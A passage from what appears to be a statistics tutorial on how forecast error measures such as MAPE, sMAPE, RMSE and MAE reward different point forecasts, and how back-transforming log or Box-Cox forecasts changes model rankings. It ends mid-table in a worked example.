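Here $c$ is the constant that makes $p_w$ a probability density. It does not depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is the original target, computed from the reweighted distribution. Gneiting calls the target of percentage error the (−1)-median, after the power of $y$ in the weight. According to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), the (−1)-median is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower.

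Squaring the percentage errors does not fix this. The forecast that minimizes the expected error is then the mean of the price distribution reweighted by $1/y^2$, which equals $E[1/Y]/E[1/Y^2]$. For the three prices, it is 67.35 dollars.

### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly a mismatch between forecasts and losses can mislead. It produces a highly volatile daily asset value, $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

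$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05$$

A turbulent day raises the variance for the next. The asset value averages 1 in the long run.

Three forecasters predict it one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each, then added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows but reports the best number for whichever loss is in use. The percentage errors below are multiples of the actual value, so 1.00 means 100 percent, except in the last column, which divides the error by the forecast instead.

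| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Error relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day, has lower absolute and percentage errors than the statistician. The optimist beats the statistician in the last column.

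The statistician reported the mean every time, but absolute error rewards the median. For the square of a mean-zero normal variable, the median is only 0.455 times the mean. Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows, reports $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ for absolute error and scores 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist's 0.96. The pessimist therefore beat the statistician only because the statistician reported the wrong number for this measure.

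Percentage error is a more extreme case because the asset value often comes very close to zero. This makes the expected percentage error infinite for any positive forecast, and the (−1)-median does not exist. In a finite sample, the score is almost proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and the optimist's score is also about 100 times as large. Mr. Bayes forecasts $10^{-10}$, which is off by 100 percent every day but still scores far better than the other forecasters' values.

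Some forecasters divide by the forecast instead, which favours high forecasts rather than low ones. The best forecast under this measure is the median of a distribution reweighted by $y$, which here is $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$.

Share prices should not produce numbers like these, because they do not come close to zero overnight. The simulated series looks more like squared daily returns, which researchers use to measure volatility. But the argument does not depend on the size of the effect. Gneiting draws on Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complained in 2009 that people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without saying what "best" means. The remedy is either to tell forecasters in advance which loss will apply, or to name a target and use a loss that is consistent for it.

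### Kolassa's version: one number cannot win on every measure

Kolassa makes the argument for practitioners in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, an answer on a statistics question-and-answer site. People who ask for a point forecast rarely say which summary of the distribution they want. According to Kolassa, when pressed, they usually want the mean, a forecast that is right on average. A low MAPE is poor evidence that they got it. Kolassa made the same argument to researchers in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), an invited commentary on the M4 competition, a successor to the M-competition.

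A six-sided die is enough to demonstrate it. The average roll is 3.5, and any forecast from 3 to 4 minimizes the expected absolute error. *Error measures* gives the expected MAPE of several forecasts:

| Forecast of the roll | Expected MAPE (percent) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81 |
| 3.5 | 71 |
| 3 | 61 |
| 2 | 52 |

This result arises because the outcomes vary widely relative to their average. Skewness plays no part, since the rolls are symmetric around 3.5. A forecast that is too high can miss by any percentage (a forecast of 3.5 misses a roll of 1 by 250 percent), but one that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, provided it isn't negative. *Error measures* warns that a forecaster with a bonus that depends on MAPE might simply cut every number the software produces by, say, 10 percent.

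Forecasters can also end up with different targets without meaning to. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) explains that a model fitted by minimizing squared error learns the mean, while one fitted by minimizing absolute error learns the median. This causes problems when the evaluation uses a different loss from the training. Suppose two analysts fit the same neural network to the same price changes, one with squared error and the other with absolute error. If the mean change is above the median, and both networks learn their targets well, the second analyst's forecasts will be lower, with a higher expected RMSE but a lower expected MAE and MAPE. A results table would present this as a difference between two models, even though both learned equally well from the same data.

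Targets also differ in whether they add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) takes two quantities that each follow a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive values, with a mean of 2. The best forecast of each is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for absolute error and 0.693 for percentage error. If the two are independent, the best forecasts of their total are as follows:

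| Loss | Sum of the two best forecasts | Best forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| Percentage error | 1.386 | 2.674 |

Of these forecasts, only the means can be added to give the best forecast of a total by the same measure. An investor who forecasts two holdings for the lowest MAPE and then adds the forecasts gets a total that is much too low, even by the standard of MAPE. The best forecast of the total for percentage error also depends on correlation, although the mean of the total is 4 in each case. It falls to 1.667 when the two quantities tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.78. It rises to 3.556 when they tend to offset each other, with a correlation of −0.66, because the total is less uncertain and there is less to gain by forecasting below the mean.

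### How strong the pull is for ordinary prices

The incentive to forecast low depends on how uncertain the price is relative to its level. A simple case gives the orders of magnitude. If the forecaster considers every price between $a$ and $b$ equally likely, the reweighted density is proportional to $1/y$ on that range, and its median is $\sqrt{ab}$. The mean is 100 dollars in each of these cases:

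| Range of possible prices | Best forecast for MAPE | Gap below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 98 to 102 | 99.98 | 0.02% |
| 90 to 110 | 99.50 | 0.5% |
| 50 to 150 | 86.60 | 13.4% |
| 10 to 190 | 43.59 | 56.4% |

Doubling a narrow range roughly quadruples the gap. For a one-day forecast of a large company's share price, the gap is too small to matter unless the models are almost tied. If MAPE reverses a ranking there, the more likely reason is that it weights dates unequally. For a forecast a year ahead, or for a volatile commodity, the gap can easily exceed the difference between two good models. Skewness widens the gap further. In one of Kolassa's examples, which uses a lognormal distribution, the best forecast is about 4.5 for squared error, 2.7 for absolute error and 1.0 for percentage error.

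Tofallis argues in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that choosing among methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low. MAPE does favor low predictions, but with narrow distributions the bias is so slight that real differences in accuracy will usually outweigh it.

One step ahead, the mean of the price is the last price plus the mean increment, and the same goes for the median. But the increment that takes the last price to the (−1)-median, the best forecast for MAPE, depends on the last price as well as on the distribution of increments. Suppose the next increment is equally likely to be −50, 0 or +50 dollars, whatever the last price. From a price of 100, the possible prices are 50, 100 and 150, as in the earlier example, and the best forecast for MAPE is an increment of −50. From a price of 1,000, the possible prices are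 950, 1,000 and 1,050, and the best forecast is an increment of 0. A model given only past increments therefore cannot learn the forecast that minimizes MAPE.

### The case for MAPE

Businesses have nevertheless used percentage errors heavily. Gneiting collected four surveys of the error measures used by companies and other organizations. In the earliest, from 1982, 9 percent of respondents used absolute percentage error and 27 percent used squared error. In the three from 1995 to 2007, between 44 and 52 percent used percentage error, and no more than 10 percent used squared error.

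MAPE is attractive partly because it is easy to understand. *Error measures* criticises MAPE strongly but concedes that a percentage is easier to interpret than a scaled error, which expresses a forecast's error as a multiple of a simple benchmark's error. MAPE's lack of units is also attractive, though *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* says only that percentage errors can "putatively" be compared across contexts. Two shares with the same MAPE may differ greatly in how hard they are to forecast.

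A better argument for percentage errors is that the loss from a bad forecast sometimes depends on the relative error. Tofallis considers relative accuracy particularly relevant when the scatter in the data grows with the value, as it does for most prices. An investor who always puts 1,000 dollars into a share holds 100 shares at a price of 10 dollars and 10 shares at a price of 100. A one-dollar forecast error therefore amounts to 100 dollars on the first holding and 10 dollars on the second. If the price was already near 10 or 100 when this investor bought, E is the better model for them in the four-date example, and the dollar-based RMSE and MAE rank the models wrongly.

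But the number of shares depends on the price at purchase, which the investor knows, whereas MAPE divides by the later price. A divisor known when the forecast is made is the same for every possible outcome, so it changes the weights between dates but leaves the best forecast for each date at the median. The investor's costs therefore justify dividing by the purchase price, but not MAPE's reward for forecasting low.

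Dividing by the later price is right in some situations. If a contract cuts an appraiser's fee by the percentage by which the valuation misses the eventual sale price, it makes sense for the appraiser to value houses somewhat below the median, and MAPE measures the average percentage cut from the fee. Anyone else who reads those valuations needs to know that the contract encourages low ones.

### What symmetric MAPE repairs

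Researchers have tried to remove the lean toward low forecasts by changing the denominator. *Symmetric MAPE*, or sMAPE, divides the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|e_i|}{\left(|\hat y_i|+|y_i|\right)/2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the forecast of $y_i$. Its history is untidy. According to Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog of the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman, Scott Armstrong proposed a version in 1985 without the absolute values in the denominator, and Spyros Makridakis proposed nearly the same measure in 1993 without mentioning Armstrong. For positive prices and forecasts, the competing definitions give the same number. Hyndsight still could not reproduce the published sMAPE results of the M3 forecasting competition with any of them. The post also corrects the 2006 paper by Hyndman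 and Koehler, which had stated the asymmetry of MAPE the wrong way round.

The word "symmetric" has caused some of the confusion because it can refer to two different comparisons, and percentage error and sMAPE are each symmetric in only one of them. Makridakis swapped the forecast and the actual value. A forecast of 150 for a price of 100 has a percentage error of 50 percent, while a forecast of 100 for a price of 150 has an error of 33 percent. sMAPE is 40 percent in both cases. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) compared forecasts equally far above and below the same actual value. If the price is 10 dollars, forecasts of 9 and 11 dollars both have a percentage error of 10 percent, but sMAPE is 10.5 percent for the low forecast and 9.5 percent for the high one.

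sMAPE does repair the three-price example. Its expected value is 55.6 percent for a forecast of 50, 35.6 percent for 100 and 46.7 percent for 150, so the mean and median forecast wins again. With the die it overshoots slightly. The best forecast is 4, at 46.2 percent, against 47.1 percent for the average roll of 3.5. That fits the finding of Tabataba (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, that sMAPE favors large forecasts, although 4 is much closer to the average than the 2 that minimizes MAPE.

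sMAPE still weights dates unequally. Models E and F have sMAPEs of 6.7 and 10.1 percent if they always forecast too high, and 7.3 and 12.1 percent if they always forecast too low. E does better either way, as it does on MAPE, while F still has the lower RMSE and MAE. Switching to sMAPE therefore won't make the rankings agree if the unequal weights caused the reversal.

sMAPE is finite but not very useful when actual values are near zero. If the actual value is exactly zero, any positive forecast scores 200 percent, whether it is one cent or a million dollars. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists this and other faults and concludes that the measure is either unnecessary or dangerous. In 2025 the practitioner journal Foresight ran a special feature in which Slawek Smyl proposed another variant, for series with many zeros. Hyndsight recommends plain MAPE where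 it makes sense, or a scaled error.

Several of Kolassa's objections concern counts, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product, and do not apply to a share price that stays well above zero. Even for such a price, raising the forecast by a cent changes sMAPE by an amount that depends on the forecast as well as the outcome, so no fixed reweighting of the predictive distribution gives the best forecast. Under MAPE, a forecaster can find the best forecast by dividing the probability of each price by that price and taking the median of the reweighted distribution. Under sMAPE, the forecaster generally has to search for it numerically, and the result has no simple interpretation for the person who uses it.

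## Turning forecasts of differences and logarithms back into prices

Converting forecasts back into prices can also change the ranking of two models. With differences, the usual mistake is adding the forecast change to the wrong starting price. With logarithms, forecasters have to take the exponential, which can magnify large errors, and decide whether to correct the result.

### Which price to add the increment to

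From the second period on, the forecaster can add the forecast increment to the actual previous price or to the model's own previous forecast. The second method is called chaining here. In the four-quarter example, where the share started at 50 dollars, the two methods give these prices:

| Quarter | Actual price | A, from actual prices | A, chained | B, from actual prices | B, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
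| 1 | 40 | 44 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 100 | 102 | 97 | 94 | 86 |
| **MAPE (percent)** | | 6.75 | 5.31 | 5.13 | 6.63 |

Model B has the lower MAPE when both models' forecasts start from actual prices, but model A does when the forecasts are chained. B's last two forecast increments were 8 and 6 dollars too low, and chaining adds those errors together.

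Adding each forecast increment to the previous quarter's actual price gives a series of one-step forecasts. Chaining the increments does not give a proper four-quarter forecast here, because both models forecast each increment using the previous quarter's price. When A forecast the last increment, its user knew that the share stood at 80 dollars and had no reason to start from 75. A proper four-quarter forecast bases all four increments only on what the forecaster knew at the origin.

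A table that mixes the methods can be very unfair. For a no-change forecast of a random walk over 250 trading days, the RMSE is the standard deviation of one day's change if each forecast starts from the previous day's actual price. If all the forecasts start from a single origin, the expected mean squared error is 125.5 times as large, so the RMSE is about 11 times as large. This mixing happens easily because many statistical packages return a whole path from the end of the training data, while machine-learning code often feeds the actual previous values into each test prediction.

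A reader can check how a set of price forecasts was built by subtracting the actual previous price from each forecast price. If the result is the forecast increment, the forecaster started from actual prices. If subtracting the previous *forecast* price gives the increment instead, the forecasts are chained. In a published table, two warning signs are unequal one-step RMSEs on prices and increments, and a no-change forecast whose one-step RMSE differs from the root mean square of the actual price changes.

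### Means add up, but medians need not

Adding the best forecast of each change to the correct starting price may still give a poor forecast of the price. Suppose that each day a share falls by 1 dollar with probability 0.6 or rises by 1.50 dollars with probability 0.4, independently of other days. The mean change is zero, so the expected price stays at its starting value, but the median change is −1 dollar. A model trained to minimize absolute error would therefore forecast a fall of 1 dollar every day, which puts the forecast price 10 dollars below the start after ten days.

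But the median change over ten days is zero. The most likely outcome is four rises and six falls, which cancel out, and the probability of fewer than four rises is only 0.38.

| | Forecast −1 every day | Forecast 0 every day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute error on each increment | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Expected absolute error on the price after ten days | 10.00 | 3.01 |

The model with the lower error on increments has more than three times the other model's error on the price, although both columns use absolute error. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, so a model trained on squared error, which forecasts the mean, would forecast zero each day and avoid the problem.

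The limits of prediction intervals generally do not add up either, as *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* points out for demand at several sites. If daily price changes are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 dollar, each has a 95 percent chance of being below 1.64 dollars. Adding ten of these limits gives 16.4 dollars, but the 95 percent limit for the ten-day change is 5.2 dollars.

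If price changes are independent and symmetrically distributed, the median of their sum equals the sum of their medians. Daily share price changes are not far from symmetric, so the gap between their mean and median is usually small, but it accumulates as the daily medians are added up. A gap of 2 cents a day grows to 5 dollars over 250 days.

### From log errors to percentage errors

A forecaster who works with log returns adds them up to get a forecast of the log price, then takes the exponential. Write $\varepsilon$ for the actual log price minus the forecast log price. The percentage error on the price depends only on $\varepsilon$:

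$$\frac{P-\hat P}{P} = 1-e^{-\varepsilon}$$

For small errors this is almost exactly $\varepsilon$. A log error of 0.02 gives a percentage error of 1.98 percent. One step ahead, MAPE on prices is therefore nearly the same measure as MAE on log returns, and the two can rank a pair of models differently only if the models' scores are close. If no log error is larger than 0.05 in either direction, a model whose MAE on log returns is more than 5.2 percent higher than another's must also have the higher MAPE. If the rankings in a one-step table differ despite a larger gap, that suggests a mistake, such as chained prices or different dates. Errors in dollars can still rank the models differently, because a dollar error is roughly the log error times the price.

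The approximation fails for large errors. A forecast log price that is 0.5 too low gives a percentage error of 39 percent, while one that is 0.5 too high gives 65 percent.

### Why the exponential of a log forecast is a median

Suppose the forecaster believes that the log price $X$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Half the probability lies below $m$, so $m is the median of $X$. The exponential function preserves order, so the median price is $e^m$.

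The mean price is higher, because the exponential stretches high outcomes more than low ones. To find it, multiply the normal density by $e^x$ and integrate:

$$E[e^X] = \int \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(x-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)dx$$

Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$x-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2} = m+\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{(x-m-s^2)^2}{2s^2}$$

The last term belongs to a normal density centered on $m+s^2$, which integrates to 1, so

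$$E[e^X] = e^{m+s^2/2}$$

The forecaster therefore gets the mean price by multiplying $e^m$ by the correction factor $\exp(s^2/2)$. The best forecast for MAPE is the median of the distribution after weighting the density by one over the price, $e^{-x}$. This weighting moves the center of the density to $m-s^2$, so the best forecast is $e^{m-s^2}$.

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the forecast error in the log price at the forecast horizon. It differs from the variance of the log price over the sample and, beyond one step, from the variance of a single log return. If the log price follows a random walk whose steps have variance $\sigma^2$, then $s^2 = h\sigma^2$ at horizon $h$.

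### One model, three winners

Suppose a model gives a lognormal distribution for the price, with a median of 100 dollars and $s=0.5$. Three analysts use the model, and each reports a different number:

| Number reported | Forecast | Expected RMSE | Expected MAE | Expected MAPE (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, $e^{m+s^2/2}$ | 113.3 | **60.4** | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Median, $e^m$ | 100.0 | 61.8 | **43.4** | 43.4 |
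| Best for MAPE, $e^{m-s^2}$ | 77.9 | 70.0 | 47.5 | **38.3** |

"Expected RMSE" means the root of the expected squared error. Each forecast has the lower error in one column, although the analysts agree on the probabilities. Replacing the median with the mean lowers RMSE by about 2 percent and raises MAPE by 16 percent.

The differences are much smaller for short forecasts of ordinary shares. With independent, normal daily log returns that have a standard deviation of 2 percent and a mean of zero, a share now at 100 dollars has these best forecasts:

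| Trading days ahead | $s$ | Mean | Median | Best for MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 100.02 | 100 | 99.96 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 100.40 | 100 | 99.20 |
| 60 | 0.155 | 101.21 | 100 | 97.63 |
| 250 | 0.316 | 105.13 | 100 | 90.48 |

For forecasts one day ahead, the choice of forecast hardly matters. At 250 days, using the median instead of the mean raises expected RMSE by only 1 percent, but the mean has an expected MAPE of 27.7 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE.

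In this table, the no-change forecast is the median. If the *price* is instead expected to have zero change, the no-change forecast is the mean, and the log price must drift down each day by half the daily variance. This puts the median after 250 days at 95.1 dollars. Two benchmarks that both assume "no drift" can therefore differ by 5 percent over long horizons, depending on whether the assumption applies to the price or its logarithm.

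The median is often reasonable to report. According to a reply to a reader's question on R-bloggers, a site that republishes posts about the programming language R, the median is suitable in most situations, but the mean is preferable when forecasts of several products have to add up to a forecast of the total. Exponentiating the limits of a prediction interval preserves its coverage, so they need no correction.

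### Smearing: a correction without the normal distribution

The factor $\exp(s^2/2)$ assumes normal log errors. Naihua Duan proposed an alternative in 1983, the *smearing estimate*, which averages the exponentials of the model's past log errors:

$$\hat P_{\text{mean}} = e^{m}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\varepsilon_i}$$

Each past error gives one possible price, $e^{m+\varepsilon_i}$, and the formula takes the mean of these prices. Suppose that 19 of 20 log errors were +0.02 and one, from a crash, was −0.38, so that they average zero. The smearing factor is then 1.0034, close to the 1.0038 from the normal formula.

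Most errors were +0.02, so the median price is $e^{m+0.02}$, about 2 percent above the uncorrected forecast and also above the mean. The exponential of a mean log forecast is the median price only when the median log error is zero, as it is when the errors are distributed symmetrically around zero. Here, the forecaster can estimate the median by adding the median past error to $m$ before taking the exponential.

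Smearing an $h$-step forecast requires $h$-step errors. If the log price is a random walk with known drift and the one-step log errors are independent and identically distributed, the forecaster can instead raise the one-step factor to the power $h$. Smearing also weights all past errors equally, so the correction is too small in turbulent periods and too large in calm ones.

### Inverting a Box-Cox transformation

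The *Box-Cox transformation* is a family that includes the logarithm. For a price $y$ and a chosen parameter $\lambda$, the transformed value is

$$w = \frac{y^\lambda-1}{\lambda}\quad(\lambda\ne0), \qquad w=\ln y\quad(\lambda=0)$$

For nonzero $\lambda$, the inverse is $y=(\lambda w+1)^{1/\lambda}$. It preserves the order of outcomes, so the inverse of a median is again a median. If $w$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the mean price is approximately

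$$(\lambda m+1)^{1/\lambda}\left[1+\frac{s^2(1-\lambda)}{2(\lambda m+1)^2}\right]$$

The correction is zero at $\lambda=1$, where the transformation only subtracts 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ the price is the square of $1+w/2$, so the formula is exact as long as $\lambda w+1$ stays positive.

Negative values of $\lambda$ are risky. With $\lambda=-0.5$, a price of 100 dollars corresponds to $w=1.8$, and the price goes to infinity as $w$ approaches 2. A forecast of 1.9 becomes 400 dollars, and a forecast of 1.99 becomes 40,000. A small error on the transformed scale can therefore dominate any average of price errors.

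### When the correction makes forecasts worse

Granger and Newbold worked out the theory of such forecasts in *Forecasting Transformed Series* (1976). They derived results for a broad class of transformations, assuming that the modeled series is normal and either stationary or stationary after differencing. The possible gain from correcting a log forecast is modest. For a lognormal price whose log has standard deviation $s$, omitting the correction raises the mean squared error by a fraction of about $s^2/4$ when $s$ is small. The exact increase is 0.25 percent for $s=0.1$ and 4.9 percent for $s=0.5$.

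Errors in estimating $s^2$ can easily do more damage than this. If $m$ is right, the correction increases squared error once the estimated variance is more than about twice the true one. Suppose a forecaster measures daily volatility at 3 percent during a turbulent spell, but it is 2 percent over the next 250 days. If the median is 100 dollars, the corrected forecast is 111.9 dollars and the true mean is 105.1, so the uncorrected forecast of 100 would have been closer.

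*Forecasting the Levels of Vector Autoregressive Log-Transformed Time Series* (Ariño and Franses, 1996; journal version 2000) extended the correction to vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several series from the past values of all of them. Ariño and Franses fitted a VAR to the logarithms of US real gross national product (GNP) and investment, using quarterly data from 1947 to 1980, and forecast the next 29 quarters, all from the end of that sample. The correction reduced MAE, MAPE and RMSE for both series. For investment, MAPE fell from 10.20 to 9.96 percent and RMSE from 66.9 to 66.3 billion dollars.

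If the model's distribution had been right, correcting upward from the median should have raised the expected MAPE. Haywood (2000), in *On log-transformations, vector autoregressions and empirical evidence*, traced the improvement to the evaluation period. The VAR missed the recession of 1981–82 and then underestimated GNP in each of the last 17 quarters, so almost any modest upward adjustment helped there. When Haywood started the same equations ten quarters earlier, all 39 predictions of GNP were too high, and any upward correction would have made every one worse. (Some of those quarters were in the data used to fit the model.)

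Haywood also tried exponential smoothing with a drift, which for these data amounted to extending the last value along a constant growth rate. The GNP results, with MAE and RMSE in billions of 1982 dollars, were:

| | VAR, uncorrected | VAR, corrected | Smoothing, uncorrected | Smoothing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 93.5 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| MAPE (percent) | 2.72 | 2.62 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
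| RMSE | 110.7 | 109.0 | 95.0 | 95.1 |

For smoothing, the correction lowered MAE and MAPE and slightly raised RMSE, the opposite of the pattern in the lognormal table. Twenty-nine forecasts from one origin share the same early mistakes, so they are weak evidence of whether a correction works in general. The significance levels that Ariño and Franses calculated by counting which forecast was closer each quarter also overstate the evidence, because they treat the quarters as independent.

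Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010; journal version 2011) tested the correction more thoroughly in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*. They simulated three related series 10,000 times, with 100 observations each, re-estimated the model each time and forecast 1 to 16 periods ahead. For nonstationary series, the uncorrected forecasts generally had the lower RMSE, and their advantage grew with the horizon. The correction helped somewhat for a random walk, but only at short horizons. It did not help at any horizon for a stationary series.

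The estimated variance explains much of this. Suppose the log price follows $x_t=\nu+\alpha x_{t-1}+u_t$, where $u_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Its forecast-error variance at horizon $h$ is

$$s^2=\sigma^2\left(1+\alpha^2+\alpha^4+\dots+\alpha^{2(h-1)}\right)$$

For a random walk, $\alpha=1$ and the sum at 16 steps is 16. If the estimate of $\alpha$ is 1.05, the sum is 36.7. With $\sigma^2=0.05$, the largest variance in the simulations, the correct factor is 1.49 but the estimated one is 2.50.

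Bårdsen and Lütkepohl then returned to the US data, moving the forecast origin forward through 65 quarters instead of using just one, and calculated RMSE separately at each horizon. The uncorrected forecasts were generally better for GNP and investment, except at short horizons, where the corrected and uncorrected forecasts were very close. They called the earlier gains "an artefact" of the way Ariño and Franses had computed RMSE. They advise using the plain exponential in practice, which suits economic series with a hundred or so observations. A forecaster with thousands of daily returns can estimate the variance more precisely, though volatility may still change after the origin.

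### Whether to take logarithms at all

The choice between modeling prices and modeling their logarithms usually matters more than the correction. *The Role of the Log Transformation in Forecasting Economic Variables* (Lütkepohl and Xu, 2009; journal version 2012) compared the two in simulations with 40 observations. When taking logarithms stabilized the variance, forecasting without them could make the mean squared error four steps ahead more than ten times as large, as it did in one case with strong growth. But when the variance was already stable without logarithms, taking them could make the mean squared error more than six times as large. The corrected and uncorrected log forecasts had almost the same mean squared error throughout.

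Lütkepohl and Xu also forecast nine stock indices one, three and six months ahead, using monthly data from 1990 to 2007. They divided the mean squared error of the uncorrected log forecasts by that of the forecasts made without logarithms. Most ratios were below 1, including 0.74 in one comparison for the Dow Jones. The highest was about 1.24, for the Euro Stoxx, but that difference was not statistically significant. The correction rarely changed the mean squared error by more than 10 percent.

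The selected models often included only an average change and did not use past changes. In those cases, the comparison was between assuming that an index grows by a constant number of points each month and assuming that it grows by a constant percentage. Constant percentage growth is usually more plausible for a share index over many years, but the result depended on the forecast period. Most ratios above 1 came from the period that included the market decline of the early 2000s.

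Results for other economic series were more mixed. For Belgian GDP, the log model's mean squared error was in a couple of cases less than a tenth of the other model's. For British consumption, it could be more than five times as high. Lütkepohl and Xu conclude that taking logarithms improves forecasts when it makes the variance more stable, and can make them considerably worse otherwise.

Mayr and Ulbricht (2007), in *Log versus level in VAR forecasting*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with about 16 million forecasts of GDP in the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. For each country, they used 6,885 VARs with logarithms and 6,885 without to forecast one to eight quarters ahead. The models without logarithms were significantly more accurate in about 16 percent of comparisons, and the log models in about 4 percent. The main result was the same with and without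 the correction. In the journal version, Mayr and Ulbricht (2015) extended the exercise to about 42 million forecasts and concluded that taking logarithms automatically is on average "at best harmless".

These millions of forecasts contain much less independent evidence than one would expect from their number, because the models share many variables and all forecast the same GDP figures, and the German data in the 2007 version allowed only 18 rounds of estimation. GDP also differs from a share price, whose typical daily change clearly grows with its level. The results are a good reason to test both versions of a model, but not to stop using log returns for prices.

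### What a benchmark of transformations found

In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) tested transformations with 11 forecasting models on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition. They used every combination of four optional steps: a Box-Cox transformation, seasonal differencing, ordinary differencing and standard scaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This gave 16 pipelines and about 5.1 million experiments. They converted all forecasts back to the original units before measuring errors.

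Their main measure was MASE, which divides the MAE on each series by the average past error of a seasonal no-change forecast. Lower values are better. Some of the results, with the same pipeline applied to all series, were:

| Model | No transformation | Differencing | Differencing and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 31.88 | 3.10 | 2.21 |
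| Informer (a transformer network) | 106.75 | 3.12 | 2.25 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.23 | 2.20 |
| PatchTST (a transformer network) | 2.77 | 3.16 | 3.04 |

ARIMA differences the data internally. PatchTST normalizes each stretch of input and reverses the normalization in its output. Models like these performed fairly well on untransformed data, while the MLP and Informer performed very poorly until Galindo Padilha and colleagues differenced or scaled the series. PatchTST beat linear regression without transformations, but linear regression was clearly ahead with differencing. A benchmark that gives every model the same raw data therefore favors those with a transformation built in. The researchers call this *structural preprocessing bias*.

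Applying the same external transformation to every model does not make the comparison fair either, because differencing made PatchTST worse. The scores also depend on how the models are trained. The table shows results for machine-learning models trained on many series at once. When the researchers trained a separate model on each series, PatchTST scored 2.27 without transformation and linear regression scored 2.28 with differencing.

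Galindo Padilha and colleagues also reported that using the best pipeline for each series would bring average gains ranging from 27 percent for ETS, a family of exponential smoothing models, to 87 percent for Informer. But these figures come from an "oracle" that picks the pipeline with the lowest error after seeing the results. This method would show a gain even if all 16 pipelines were equally good, because the lowest of 16 noisy errors is usually below any particular one. A forecaster who had to choose in advance would gain less.

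The gains do not separate the models as clearly as the general argument suggests. Linear regression, which has no built-in transformation, gained 34 percent on average, less than PatchTST's 41 percent. These figures average the percentage gain on each series. Linear regression's mean MASE fell by a larger 48 percent, from 2.87 to 1.48, because series with large errors count for more in that mean.

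Some back-transformed forecasts were so large that linear regression had an average MASE of about $10^{37}$ when the pipeline combined Box-Cox with both kinds of differencing. The researchers explain that differencing series with no seasonal pattern in this way amplified the noise, and the inverse Box-Cox step then magnified the errors exponentially. Adding up the forecast changes makes this worse over long horizons. If a model of log returns is 0.5 too high at each of 48 hourly steps, the final forecast log price is 24 too high, and the forecast price is 26 billion times the actual price.

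Even Box-Cox on its own made the error measures disagree about linear regression:

| Measure | No transformation | Box-Cox |
|---|---|---|
| MASE | 2.87 | 3.75 |
| RMSE | 721.7 | 949.8 |
| MAE | 614.3 | 732.0 |
| sMAPE (percent) | 10.93 | 10.73 |

Box-Cox appears to hurt accuracy on the first three measures and to help slightly on sMAPE. A few exploding forecasts would produce this pattern, because sMAPE cannot exceed 200 percent, while the other measures have no upper limit. In the most extreme pipeline, the average MASE was about $10^{37}$, but the sMAPE of linear regression was an ordinary 12.15 percent. Unlike sMAPE, MAPE would have revealed the exploding forecasts.

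## Finding what reversed a ranking, with published cases

RMSE on price changes and MAPE on prices differ in three ways. MAPE uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, prices instead of price changes, and a division by the price. To find out which difference reversed a ranking, an analyst can introduce them one at a time, keeping the same forecasts, dates and horizons throughout. That means calculating four measures in order and noting where the two models change places:

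| The order flips between | Cause |
|---|---|
| RMSE on increments and MAE on increments | Squaring gives large errors extra weight |
| MAE on increments and MAE on prices | Errors add up or cancel over the horizon |
| MAE on prices and MAPE on prices | Each error counts relative to the price |

### An example with two reversals

Suppose models G and H each forecast a price two steps ahead from two origins. The price goes from 10 dollars to 11 and then 12 after the first origin, and from 100 dollars to 104 and then 108 after the second.

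| Last known price | Step | Actual increment | G's forecast increment | H's forecast increment | G's price error | H's price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
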